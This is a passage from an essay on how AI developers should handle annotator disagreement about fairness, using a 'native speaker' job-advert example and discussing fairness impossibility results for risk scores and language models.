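Fazelpour and Fleisher also reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only for subjective questions. They describe an evaluator who notices a privacy risk in an AI's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so she looks like an outlier in a majority vote. The objection to the vacancy is also partly factual, because it depends on whether a bilingual person can write perfect English. An annotator who hadn't thought about that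 might change their answer after reading the objection.

For this reason, they want annotators to explain their judgments and, where practical, respond to each other. Discussion takes time and can cause friction, so they suggest showing people opposing views only where this is most useful. If the native speakers read the bilingual applicant's objection and most still called the vacancy fair, the developer could examine their reasons. If many changed their minds, the original 77% would have reflected an oversight more than a difference in values.

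Arzberger and colleagues want the records to show where each judgment came from, including whether the annotator relied on personal experience or on sympathy with others, and how uncertain the annotator was. Some of their annotators volunteered this kind of information. One White man said he occasionally had difficulty relating to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and a Black woman wrote that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. A developer might reasonably give these annotators' fairness judgments less weight on those subjects. This would be more precise than assuming that all White men or all non-disabled people have the same blind spot.

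Even a complete record of annotators' answers is limited by the categories they can use. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) warns of "ontological flattening", in which developers reduce contested meanings to a restricted category or rule and treat it as neutral. If the only options are "fair" and "unfair", an annotator can't record that the language requirement is acceptable for this job but insulting in its wording, and storing every answer separately wouldn't recover that view.

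The practical objection is that an employer who asks a chatbot for an advertisement still needs one text. Giving space to every objection could also mislead people about questions that have a well-supported answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that not every minority view should be preserved. They favour presenting competing views in a balanced way when they are equally justified, and in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide whether the 77% are a justified consensus or a majority that has missed something, because the percentage doesn't show which.

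One reply is that the developer can keep the disagreement in the records and still give the user a single default. The chatbot could write "fluent English" and explain that "native" would exclude qualified bilingual applicants, and the employer could change it back. This compromise works well here because the employer loses almost nothing by using the alternative wording. If the job were to record dialogue in a particular regional accent, dropping the native-speaker requirement might make the recording worse, and the developer could not tell how much that matters from a record of who objected.

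### What the impossibility results leave open

Two arguments that complete fairness is impossible might seem to make the choice between these positions pointless. The older one is *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which concerns scores that predict something about people, such as whether an applicant will pass a writing test. It considers three requirements:

- **Calibration:** in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should pass, and likewise for every other score.
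- **Balance for those who pass:** they should have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for those who fail:** they should also have the same average score in each group.

Suppose 60% of native speakers and 40% of non-native speakers would pass. Let x be the average score of those who pass and y the average score of those who fail. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its pass rate, so

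0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the scores predict every result perfectly. Any realistic score has to break at least one requirement when the groups' pass rates differ.

The proof shows that these requirements conflict, but not which one a developer should give up. An expert, the people affected or a fair vote could make that choice, and the four positions differ on which should. The proof also applies to predictions that later events can confirm, whereas no later event can show whether an advertisement was fair. Replacing "native" with "fluent" doesn't require choosing between the three requirements. Still, the proof gives developers a reason not to treat all disagreement as error, since two careful annotators could favour different requirements without either making a mistake.

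*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) concludes that guaranteeing a general-purpose language model meets a formal definition of fairness is intractable, even by a single nontrivial measure. These definitions were designed for narrow uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, while the model behind a chatbot serves many populations and purposes with different requirements.

That conclusion is about certifying a model across all its uses. Some judgments about a particular text in a known setting can still be better than others. But the conclusion is an argument against a developer applying the verdict on this vacancy wherever the words "native speaker" appear, since a linguist studying how children acquire English may have a good reason to recruit only native speakers.

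The paper also argues that fairness does not compose, meaning that parts that are each fair can form an unfair whole. For example, an employer might use two tests, each of which passes half the native speakers and half the non-native speakers. If the same native speakers pass both tests, but non-native speakers' results on the two are unrelated, then half the native speakers remain and only a quarter of the non-native speakers do. Correcting the advertisement would not fix this disparity, and annotators who saw only the advertisement could not have noticed it.
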